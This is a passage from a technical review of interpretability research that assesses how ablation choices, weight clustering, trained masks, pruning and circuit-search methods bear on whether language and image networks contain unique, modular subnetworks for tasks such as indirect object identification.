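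Haider and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that zero or mean ablation leads the search to a solution the intact model never uses. For example, if later layers depend on a constant that zero ablation removes, the search will favour neurons that compensate for the loss. Many of the circuits that Drori found with zero ablation failed on new kinds of prompt, which offers some support for this concern.

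Both arguments can be right. Interchange ablation can leave out neurons that the task needs, and zero ablation can include neurons that the intact model doesn't use for the task.

The choice of ablation also affects how modular a model appears. Suppose two tasks each use 20 neurons of their own and the same 80 others, which keep the output in English. Under zero ablation, each mask has to keep all 100 of its neurons, so the masks share 80 of 120 neurons, an IoU of 67%. Under interchange ablation with pairs of English prompts, the 80 shared neurons have the same values in both runs, so the search can drop them without affecting the output. The masks then share no neurons, and the IoU is 0%. Both figures are correct, but the second counts only neurons whose values differ between the paired prompts.

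Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed a different replacement, which they call "peak ablation". They assume that each unit has a default value, which it leaves only when something relevant appears in the input. On this assumption, ablation can do harm both by removing information and by moving the unit away from its default. To limit the second kind of harm, they divide the unit's activations on ordinary data into narrow bins and use the value at the centre of the fullest bin.

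They tested it on the output channels of attention heads. The table shows how often three language models predicted the right token with a random half of the channels ablated. RoBERTa fills in missing words, and the other two predict the next token. The last row gives the best result from three versions that took values from random or generated text.

| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | RoBERTa Large (%) |
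|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| From other text | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 |

Zero, mean and peak ablation all replace a channel with a constant, so they remove the same information, and any difference between them must come from the choice of constant. In Mistral, that choice made a difference of 3.3 points, while the model lost 8.8 points even under peak ablation. The ranking also varied, and when the researchers ablated 90% of RoBERTa's channels, zero ablation did best and peak ablation did worst of the three constants.

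The constants probably gave similar results because most of these channels are centred on zero. The researchers avoided MLP neurons because the neurons' nonlinearity favours positive values, and the choice of constant could matter more there. The poor results in the last row aren't evidence against interchange ablation as circuit studies use it, because those studies take values from a closely matched prompt. The experiment didn't involve a search, so it can't show whether zero ablation leads a search to compensating solutions.

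### Clusters in shuffled networks

Some researchers look for modules without choosing a task. They treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a connection, then look for clusters of neurons that connect mainly to one another. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) measures the quality of such a division with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

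n-cut = sum over clusters of (connection strength leaving the cluster / total connection strength at its neurons)

With four clusters, an n-cut of 2.0 means that, on average, half of the total connection strength of a cluster's neurons goes to neurons outside the cluster. A lower n-cut means a more modular network.

The experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The researchers trained them on small images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) or CIFAR-10 (photographs), then pruned 90% of the weights while continuing to train. They trained ten networks for each row of the table. For comparison, they took each finished network, shuffled the weights within every layer 320 times and looked for the best clusters in each shuffled version.

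| Images | Dropout | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Pruning makes a network look more modular even when the surviving connections are in random places, so comparing pruned networks only with unpruned ones overstates the effect of training. Networks with fresh random weights and no pruning had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, and the trained, pruned MNIST networks scored at least 0.3 lower. But the shuffled networks, which have the same number of zeros in random places, scored almost as low as the trained ones. Without dropout, the arrangement of the weights accounts for only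 about 0.04 of that difference, and the rest comes from sparsity.

Dropout made the real difference larger. This surprised the researchers, who had thought it might make the network less modular by pushing neurons to rely on many others.

A low n-cut also doesn't show that the clusters perform separate functions. The researchers trained some networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. Without dropout, the networks memorised the labels, and their n-cut was 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST and lower than all of their shuffles. Memorising noise has no obvious subtasks that could be split between clusters. Networks trained on 60,000 noise images failed to learn them and were no more modular than their shuffles. Such clusters seem to accompany learning in general, whether or not the task has parts.

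Two later papers replaced this one. One of them, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), made the comparison with shuffled weights part of the definition. It calls the n-cut a network's absolute clusterability and the network's position among its shuffled versions its relative clusterability. Large public networks trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. In small convolutional networks, a type designed for images, pruning did not raise relative clusterability.

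Filan and colleagues also tried a task with two separable halves. They trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side. A network could process each digit separately and combine the results at the end. In a control task, both digits were the same and the network only had to name the digit. The two kinds of network had similar absolute clusterability, but those trained on the sums were more clusterable relative to shuffled versions of themselves.

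Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) then tested whether the clusters had any function in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed each cluster, one layer at a time, and compared the damage with that from removing 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. In most networks, unusually many clusters were more important than the random sets, though the typical cluster often was not. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, removing a cluster did less damage on average than removing a random set, even though some clusters were far more important than chance would predict.

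The neurons within a cluster did have something in common. In most of the networks, Hod and colleagues could design an image that activated a whole cluster more strongly than an image designed the same way could activate a random set of neurons. But they found little sign that clusters specialised in particular classes, since removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly across classes, on average, than removing a random set did. They recommend using the clusters to find groups of neurons worth studying, not to explain what those groups do.

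### Masks for addition and multiplication

Csordás and colleagues argue that connections alone can't define a module, and that one should start from a function and look for the weights that perform it. They trained networks to add or multiply two numbers between 0 and 99 and give the last two digits of the result. They then trained one mask for each operation.

In a plain feedforward network, the addition mask scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication, and the multiplication mask was almost as one-sided. These results look like clear evidence of two modules. But each mask had trained under a penalty that removed everything its own task didn't need, so failure on the other task was to be expected. A better test is to remove the weights in one mask and leave all the others:

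| Weights removed | Network | Addition (%) | Multiplication (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mask | Feedforward | 13 | 69 |
| Multiplication mask | Feedforward | 20 | 17 |
| Addition mask | LSTM | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication mask | LSTM | 1 | 2 |

In the LSTM, an older type of network that processes its input in steps, removing the weights in either mask destroyed both addition and multiplication. In the feedforward network, multiplication partly survived without the addition weights, but addition mostly failed without the multiplication weights. The two abilities are much less separate than they appear from the masks' own scores.

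The overlap between these masks is also hard to interpret because the multiplication mask has 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. Even if the multiplication mask contained every addition weight, the IoU would be only 1/3.8, or 26%. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 100% in that case.

Their second experiment tested whether a network reuses the same part for the same job. Each network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to give both a + b and c + d. The networks learned addition twice, in largely separate places, instead of using one adder for both sums. The two masks shared few weights, and when the researchers removed the weights for the first sum from the feedforward network, its accuracy fell to 20% on that sum and stayed at 94% on the second. After the same removal, the LSTM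 scored 2% and 100%.

To check whether their method could detect sharing, the researchers edited a trained network, copying the input and output weights of the first sum to the second so that the two sums were identical to the hidden layers. The masks then showed almost perfect sharing in those layers. This result also weakens the objection about interchangeable neurons, since two separately trained masks selected nearly the same weights.

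These tests show that masks can find parts that are separate in the network itself. But the divisions followed the inputs and outputs more than the operation. Two different operations shared more weights when their inputs and outputs were the same than a single operation did when these differed. If language models behave similarly, low overlap between French and English neurons might reflect different input and output tokens more than different ways of processing meaning.

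Another result suggests that masks can make a part look more necessary than it is. Csordás and colleagues removed only the hidden weights for one sum. In the feedforward network, accuracy on that sum fell to 7% when the first and last layers kept only the weights from a mask for the whole task, but was around 90% when those two layers kept all their weights. They think the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the task, but they don't know why it behaves this way. The mask on the outer layers may have disconnected the other subnetworks, leaving the network dependent on the one still connected.

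They also looked for weights that an image network uses for only one of its ten classes. They compared a mask trained on all the classes with one trained with a class left out. In their small network, leaving a class out lowered accuracy on that class by 40–60%, with little effect on the others. Without the weights for "airplane", the network tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships, which often have the same blue background.

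The clusters Hod and colleagues studied showed almost no such specialisation. The two results are compatible because only the masks were trained to separate one class from the rest. Weights that serve a single class need not be strongly connected to one another.

### Pruning networks with a known structure

Researchers rarely know what structure a trained network should have. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, avoided this problem by building tasks from simple logical operations, so that they knew every step needed to compute the answer. One task consists of two unrelated halves, in which the first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs and the other two outputs only on the other two inputs.

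To see whether a network had the same two halves, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path from an input to an output, then added up the products for each pair of input and output. In a network with two separate halves, the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs should be much weaker than those between related ones. This was true of ordinary networks with one hidden layer. Networks with two or three hidden layers showed no statistically clear difference at any of the three widths they tried.

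These networks had learned the task perfectly, so changing an unrelated input could not have changed any of their answers. The paths from unrelated inputs to those answers must have cancelled out or remained inactive. A network can therefore keep two functions separate in its behaviour even when its weights show no division between them, and a method that uses only the weights will miss this separation.

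Patil and colleagues then pruned the networks by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining, for as long as each network could recover its original accuracy. After pruning, the two halves were clearly separate.

In another task, all 16 outputs depended on a bottleneck of three intermediate results and then two. The ordinary networks spread this work over nearly all their hidden units, however many they had. Pruning weights usually recovered the two-unit step but not the three-unit step. The researchers suggest that early pruning removes some connections from every unit, so none stays connected densely enough to compute the three results. When they pruned whole units first and then weights, both steps appeared. They scored each unit by the size of its activation times the gradient of the loss, which is similar to the attribution scores used for neurons in language models.

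The experiment shows that pruning can reveal the structure of a task, and that the order of pruning matters. It is weaker evidence about the structure of the original network, because Patil and colleagues retrained the weights after every round, so the final network is not just a part of the one they started with. By their own measure, the deeper networks had no clear division into modules before pruning and had one afterwards. The modules were correct for the task, but pruning and retraining had produced them. A mask on frozen weights can't reorganise a network to the same extent, although the results from random networks show that it can still greatly change the network's behaviour.

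### Controls that could separate the explanations

Each explanation for an apparent module makes a prediction that a control can test:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Result if the model really has the module |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons from the same layers, equal in number and typical activation | Removing any set this large and active would do similar harm | Removing the module harms its own task far more than the random sets do, and other tasks no more |
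| The full search on untrained or shuffled weights | The search or the measure produces modules by itself | The search fails or needs many more neurons |
| A model with planted modules, some shared and some separate | The sparsity penalty splits neurons that tasks share | The masks overlap where the researchers planted sharing and separate where they didn't |
| Held-out data, including new kinds of prompt | The mask has fitted its training prompts | The circuit still works and makes the same mistakes as the full model |

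Matching on activation matters because very active neurons often affect every task. Hod and colleagues used only 19 random sets, so even the strongest possible result, a module beating all 19, would happen by chance one time in 20. Testing many modules requires more random sets or, as in their paper, a statistical test over all the modules together.

Shuffled weights match a trained model more closely than fresh random weights do, because they keep each layer's mix of large and small values. Neither can replace searching the trained model for a subnetwork that performs a task the full model can't do.

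New prompts should include cases where a shortcut and the claimed mechanism give different answers. The failures of Drori's pronoun circuits appeared only when both names had the same gender, so more prompts of the original kind would not have revealed them.

Planted modules are the most direct control, but they are hard to build in a large language model. Copying weights worked for Csordás and colleagues because their network had separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. In a language model, one could fine-tune only a chosen set of neurons on a new skill, confirm that the skill disappears when they are removed, and check whether the extraction method returns that set. One could also teach two skills to the same neurons, then to a separate set for each skill, and test whether the method can tell the two cases apart.

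## Whether a behaviour has one subnetwork or many

A subnetwork could pass all of those controls without being the only one that does. If a second search finds a different set of units that performs the task equally well, it is hard to call either set the mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for such alternatives, mostly in GPT-2 small, but it tests sets of edges between components rather than sets of neurons. The researchers argue that most work on circuits assumes what they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, that each ability of a model has a single internal mechanism or nearly so.

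### Searching for a second answer

The method finds one sheaf with DiscoGP, then searches again with an extra term in the loss:

overlap penalty = (sum of σ(l) over the edges already used) / (number of edges in the model)

Here σ(l) is the probability that the new sheaf keeps an edge. DiscoGP's ordinary sparsity term already penalises every edge in the same way, so if the two terms have equal weight, an edge from the first sheaf receives twice the penalty of a new one. The search can still keep such an edge if it helps enough.

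For indirect object identification (IOI), this gave two sheaves that both chose the right name on 100% of prompts. The model has about 32,500 edges. One sheaf uses 1,158 of them and the other 1,289, with 96 in common, an IoU of 4.1%. The complements of the two sheaves scored 46.2% and 45.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

This overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though the researchers describe it as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500), with a standard deviation of about 6.5, for an IoU of 1.9%. Part of the excess may arise because the edges of a working sheaf have to form paths from input to output, which random edges often don't.

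The pair also seems to be an extreme case. In a separate series of 20 searches with the penalty, the first two sheaves had an IoU of 12.9%. Without the penalty, two searches that differed only in their random seed produced sheaves with an IoU of 18.5%. These sheaves shared 292 edges, compared with about 27 expected by chance. So the unpenalised search finds many of the same edges each time, though most of each sheaf still changes from run to run.

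Results were similar for grammatical agreement and for a task about documenting Python code. With the penalty, pairs of sheaves had IoUs between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every sheaf scored above 91%. When only the seeds differed, the IoUs were between 19.7% and 26.4%.

Yu and colleagues had earlier found that their sheaves for agreement with regular and irregular nouns shared 21% of their edges. Two sheaves for the same kind of noun that differ only in seed share about 20% to 23%, so 21% is about as high as the method produces even when the task doesn't change. The comparison is rough, because Yu and colleagues masked weights as well as edges, but it suggests that the two tasks use largely the same connections.

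The two IOI sheaves also use many of the same components. They contain 67.7% and 73.0% of the model's components, with an IoU of 64.2%. Random sets of these sizes would have an IoU of about 54%. The sheaves therefore differ mainly in how they connect components, which is a weaker difference than using separate parts of the model.

### What twenty sheaves have in common

The researchers then ran 20 searches for each task. With the penalty, the IOI sheaves averaged 99.6% accuracy with about 929 edges each. Only 11 (0.15%) of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one sheaf appeared in all 20. The researchers take this as evidence that the sheaves do not converge on a common core.

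That percentage is hard to interpret because adding runs can only shrink the set of edges found in every run and enlarge the set found in at least one. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly share no edge, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges. The real sheaves cover about half as many, so they are concentrated in the same part of the model.

With everything except the 11 shared edges set to zero, the model still chose the right name on over 90% of prompts. The other 900 or so edges in a typical sheaf therefore add less than ten percentage points to its accuracy. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that some of these extra edges may be noise.

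This weakens IoU as a measure of whether two mechanisms differ. Two sheaves of 929 edges that shared only those 11 would have an IoU of 0.6%, even though they shared most of what matters. Weighting each edge by its effect on the answer would make the comparison more informative.

### A sheaf with three edges

The researchers tested smaller and smaller parts of the 11-edge sheaf and found one with only three edges that scored 86.7% on its own. These edges form a chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of one attention head in layer 10, and then to the output.

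The sheaf has no edges into the head's queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. Without those edges, the head can't single out a particular name and attends to all tokens equally. It may still favour the right name because the wrong name appears twice in an IOI prompt and the right name only once. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand, this head lowers the score of any name it attends to. If it does the same here, it lowers the repeated name's score about twice as much, which leaves the right name ahead.

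Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. If it is right, the three-edge sheaf will fail on prompts that mention both names twice. If the sheaf fails on those prompts and the full model passes, the sheaf's 86.7% comes from a shortcut and is little evidence of how the model solves the task.

The researchers also removed the three edges from the full model, leaving every other edge in place:

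| Edges removed | IOI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0 |
| Any one of the three | 99.8 to 99.9 |
| Any two | 31.3 to 31.6 |
| All three | 31.2 |

The paper concludes that none of the three is indispensable. That is true of each edge alone, but removing two edges out of about 32,500 makes the model choose the wrong name more than two thirds of the time. A model with many independent routes to the answer should still choose the right name after losing two edges. The result is also odd because removing one edge already breaks the chain, so removing a second should add little. The paper doesn't explain why the second removal has such a large effect.

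Two other tests also suggest that the three edges are essential. Without them, the sheaves from the earlier searches averaged 52.3%, close to guessing. When the researchers excluded all three edges from the start, DiscoGP found no sheaf for the whole task that scored above 80%.

However, the search did find sparse, accurate sheaves without these edges once the researchers split the prompts into two kinds. In one kind, the answer is the second name, as in "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to". In the other, the answer is the first name, as in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to". The researchers conclude that the three edges seem indispensable only when IOI is treated as a single task.

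There is a simpler explanation. Within each half, the right name is always in the same position, so a sheaf can succeed by always choosing the second name (or the first), without working out which name the sentence repeats. Only the mixed prompts rule this out, so success on one half doesn't show that the model can identify the recipient without the three edges. Testing each sheaf on the other half would help distinguish the two explanations.

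*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits for several variants of the same task and tested each circuit on the other variants, where many failed. In all three models, some pairs of IOI variants had circuits that each failed on the other's prompts. The variants may use different mechanisms, or each search may have found a shortcut that works only for its own variant. Either way, the number of circuits a behaviour seems to have depends partly on which prompts researchers group together as one task.

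### How one decision can have thousands of subnetworks

Suppose that 20 neurons each add 0.3 to a decision that needs a total of 1.0. Three neurons add only 0.9 and four add 1.2, so any four form a minimal subnetwork. There are 4,845 such subnetworks, and up to five of them can be chosen without sharing a neuron. If a search returns four neurons, those four do contribute to the decision, but they are no more important than the other 16. The best description of the model is that all 20 neurons contribute, for a total of 6.0.

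This example differs from the IOI sheaves, whose complements fail at the task. Here, the neurons left out of a subnetwork could still make the right decision, as with the 100 interchangeable neurons described earlier.

The example matches the GPT-2 results better if we add one neuron that all 20 depend on. A subnetwork then consists of that neuron and any four of the others. There are still 4,845 subnetworks, and two can have an IoU as low as 1/9, or 11%. But every complement fails, because it lacks the neuron that the others depend on. GPT-2 similarly seems to have a few shared edges that the task depends on and many interchangeable ones.

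The researchers also give a proof that different circuits can do the same job. It makes a similar assumption, that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output scores on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. The proof divides the possible sums into small cells of width δ. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell, so their scores differ by at most δ. If a cell contains enough circuits, two of them must also overlap little. Small differences in the scores can't change the model's preferred answer when it leads by a wide enough margin.

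The counting step requires

number of ways to choose s edges from E > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where B is the largest effect of any single edge and D is the number of prompts times the number of scores per prompt. In the proof, each attention head and each MLP layer counts as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. The right-hand side is at least 2^D. With 200 prompts and one score for each, it is at least 2^200, so the condition fails. The graph in the experiments has many more edges, which makes the condition easier to meet. Circuits may also coincide when it fails, because the effects of different edges are related, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

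The proof also assumes that the circuits it considers stay close to the full model. Without this assumption, two circuits in the same cell would still behave alike, but both could behave differently from the full model. The proof therefore shows how a model could have several faithful circuits with little overlap, but not that GPT-2 must have them.

### Backup heads

This kind of redundancy differs from that of the backup heads Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, which do little until researchers ablate the main heads, then take over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) describes a similar response to removing a whole head or layer. In the example above, all 20 neurons contribute all the time, whereas a backup neuron would add 0 until another neuron stopped working, then add 0.3.

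A description of the main circuit can fully explain how the undamaged model produces a behaviour if the alternative circuits are only backups, but it is incomplete if they are all normally active.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* claims that its sheaves are all active during normal operation. But its main test runs each sheaf with everything outside it set to zero, which could let a backup take over. To show that all the sheaves are normally active, the paper would need to measure how much each contributes in the intact model.

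### How stable the search is

The same paper repeats the IOI searches with other methods. For ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time, the researchers changed only the order in which it went through the heads within each layer. That order is arbitrary and should not affect the result. For Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, they changed the random seed.

| Method | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every run | Average accuracy (%) |
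|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, interchange ablation | 353 | 174 | 90.8 |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 87.5 |
| Edge Pruning, matching the whole output | 499 | 226 | 97.0 |
| Edge Pruning, task loss only | 320 | 35 | 98.7 |
| DiscoGP, no overlap penalty | 987 | 20 | 100.0 |

The DiscoGP row covers 20 runs and the other rows may cover fewer, so comparisons within a method are more reliable than those between methods. About half of an average ACDC circuit recurred in every run under interchange ablation, compared with 14% under zero ablation.

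The two versions of Edge Pruning differ only in their loss. One rewards the circuit for matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, and the other only for getting the task right. The lowest IoU between any two runs was 0.34 with the first loss and 0.064 with the second. Given the circuits' sizes, the least similar pair shared about half of their edges with the first loss and about an eighth with the second. On the Python task, the lowest IoUs were 0.34 and 0.11, but the circuits trained to match the full model's probabilities were much less accurate there than those trained only to get the task right (88.3% against 99.8%).

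The researchers regard the greater stability as an artefact, suggesting that matching the whole output makes the search keep edges unrelated to the task. That may be so, but a task loss is also easy to satisfy. Many circuits can rank the right one of two names higher, but far fewer can reproduce the model's probabilities for all tokens. Matching the whole output is therefore the stricter test of whether a circuit explains what the model itself computes, even if the circuit contains more than the task needs.

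EAP has no random seed, but its circuits changed when the researchers replaced the names in the prompts, for example John and Mary with Alice and Bob. The circuits found with different names overlapped less the larger they were. Neuron rankings from different scoring methods also agree less further down the list.

### Five seeds, but not necessarily the same neurons

Haider and colleagues tested their node-pruning method on IOI in Llama 3.2 1B with five random seeds, and report that it "consistently recovers the same circuits". Across the five seeds, accuracy and other performance measures stayed about the same, and the method kept much the same attention heads and removed a similar share of each layer's units.

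These results don't show whether the same neurons recur. The model has 8,192 neurons in each layer. If two runs each kept 2,000 random neurons per layer, their layer profiles would match exactly, but they would share only about 490 neurons per layer, an IoU of 14%. The appendix plots heads and layer profiles but gives no overlap for individual neurons, so the claim of stability holds for the circuit's coarse structure but is untested for most of its units.

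The method's interchange ablation and its reward for matching the full model's output should both make results more stable across seeds. But agreement between seeds can't rule out other circuits, because a search may find the same one every time even when several exist. Ruling them out would require pushing the search away from the first circuit it finds, as the overlap penalty does.

### Subnetworks that agree until the test changes

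Two subnetworks with the same score may still do different things. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studied this in BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models can often answer correctly by checking whether the sentences share words. Harder test sentences reveal when a model relies on this shortcut. For example, "The doctor advised the president" doesn't imply "The president advised the doctor", although both sentences use the same words.

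They pruned the model with 12 random seeds to about half its heads and MLP layers, using mean ablation and rewarding each subnetwork for matching the full model's predictions. On ordinary test sentences, all 12 subnetworks came within 3 percentage points of the full model. On the harder ones, they differed widely:

| | Subject and object swapped (%) | "If" sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7 | 33.0 |
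| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5 | 50.2 |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4 | 18.0 |

An "if" sentence such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply that the actor ran. Neither subnetwork faithfully represents the full model, although ordinary test sentences would not have revealed this. The IOI sheaves need a similar check because they all come from the same 15 sentence templates, so their matching accuracy doesn't establish that they would behave alike on other sentences.

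Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence against one possible explanation, that the model contains several separate subnetworks, some of which generalise and some of which don't. Nine attention heads appeared in all of the subnetworks, including sparser ones that failed on nearly all the harder sentences. Twelve equally sparse random subnetworks would share fewer than 0.0001 heads on average.

The same nine heads also appeared in subnetworks from earlier in training, before the model could handle the harder sentences. As the model learned to handle them, the smallest subnetwork that could match its performance on those sentences grew. This is more consistent with the model adding parts to an existing core than with it switching to a competing solution.

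Several of the nine heads attend to words that appear in both sentences, so they seem to support the shortcut. But removing three of them lowered accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary sentences fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The parts of the model that overcome the shortcut in harder cases apparently depend on what these heads compute.

As in the IOI sheaves, a small core recurs with different parts around it. However, Bhaskar and colleagues worked with whole heads and MLP layers, and their search never removed an MLP layer. They found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2 but caution that much larger models may behave differently.

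### Small networks with several valid explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether the usual criteria for an explanation pick out a single one, which would make that explanation identifiable. They studied networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. According to the summary of their findings in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), one network can have several circuits that make no errors, one circuit can have several interpretations, and several algorithms can match the network's internal causes and effects.

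The last two kinds of ambiguity would remain even if every search returned the same neurons. For example, a network that detects when exactly one of two inputs is on could check that at least one is on, but not both. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then combine the results. If the same neurons fit both descriptions under the usual tests, finding them isn't enough to determine which algorithm the network uses.

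The result gives reason to doubt the criteria, but it is weaker evidence about how many explanations a language model allows. A small network trained on a simple task may allow more, because a language model's neurons also have to work on many other tasks. Those other tasks could help rule out some explanations, but circuit studies rarely use them for this.

### Evidence from neurons

The closest counterpart for neurons is *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tests models from three families on two-step questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. The researchers took the group of neurons that a typical circuit study would report and tested every subset of it. This is practical only for small groups, since ten neurons have 1,024 subsets and 30 have over a billion.

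They found that more than one set of neurons can be sufficient for an answer, which matches the results for edges. In one of their studies, zero ablation and replacement with values from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so whether a neuron looks redundant can depend on which value replaces its activation. Their test can find redundancy within the reported group, but not a second group elsewhere in the model that could do the same job.

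The neurons in a task's circuit also vary from one prompt to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracts a separate circuit for each example of a task and checks how much they overlap. Circuits made of whole components consisted largely of the same MLP layers across examples, and ablating these circuits damaged an unrelated task about as much as their own. With neuron circuits, ablating a task's own neurons harmed it far more than ablating another task's neurons did, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only a small part of each example's circuit.

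This kind of variation can occur without redundancy, because two questions about capitals involve different cities and the model may need different neurons for each. But it means a single neuron circuit for a whole task may leave out most of what the model uses on any one prompt.

A direct test of whether a behaviour has more than one neuron subnetwork would be to repeat the search with a penalty for selecting the neurons found the first time. Haider and colleagues' method could do this with little change, because its loss already includes the probability that each neuron's gate is open.
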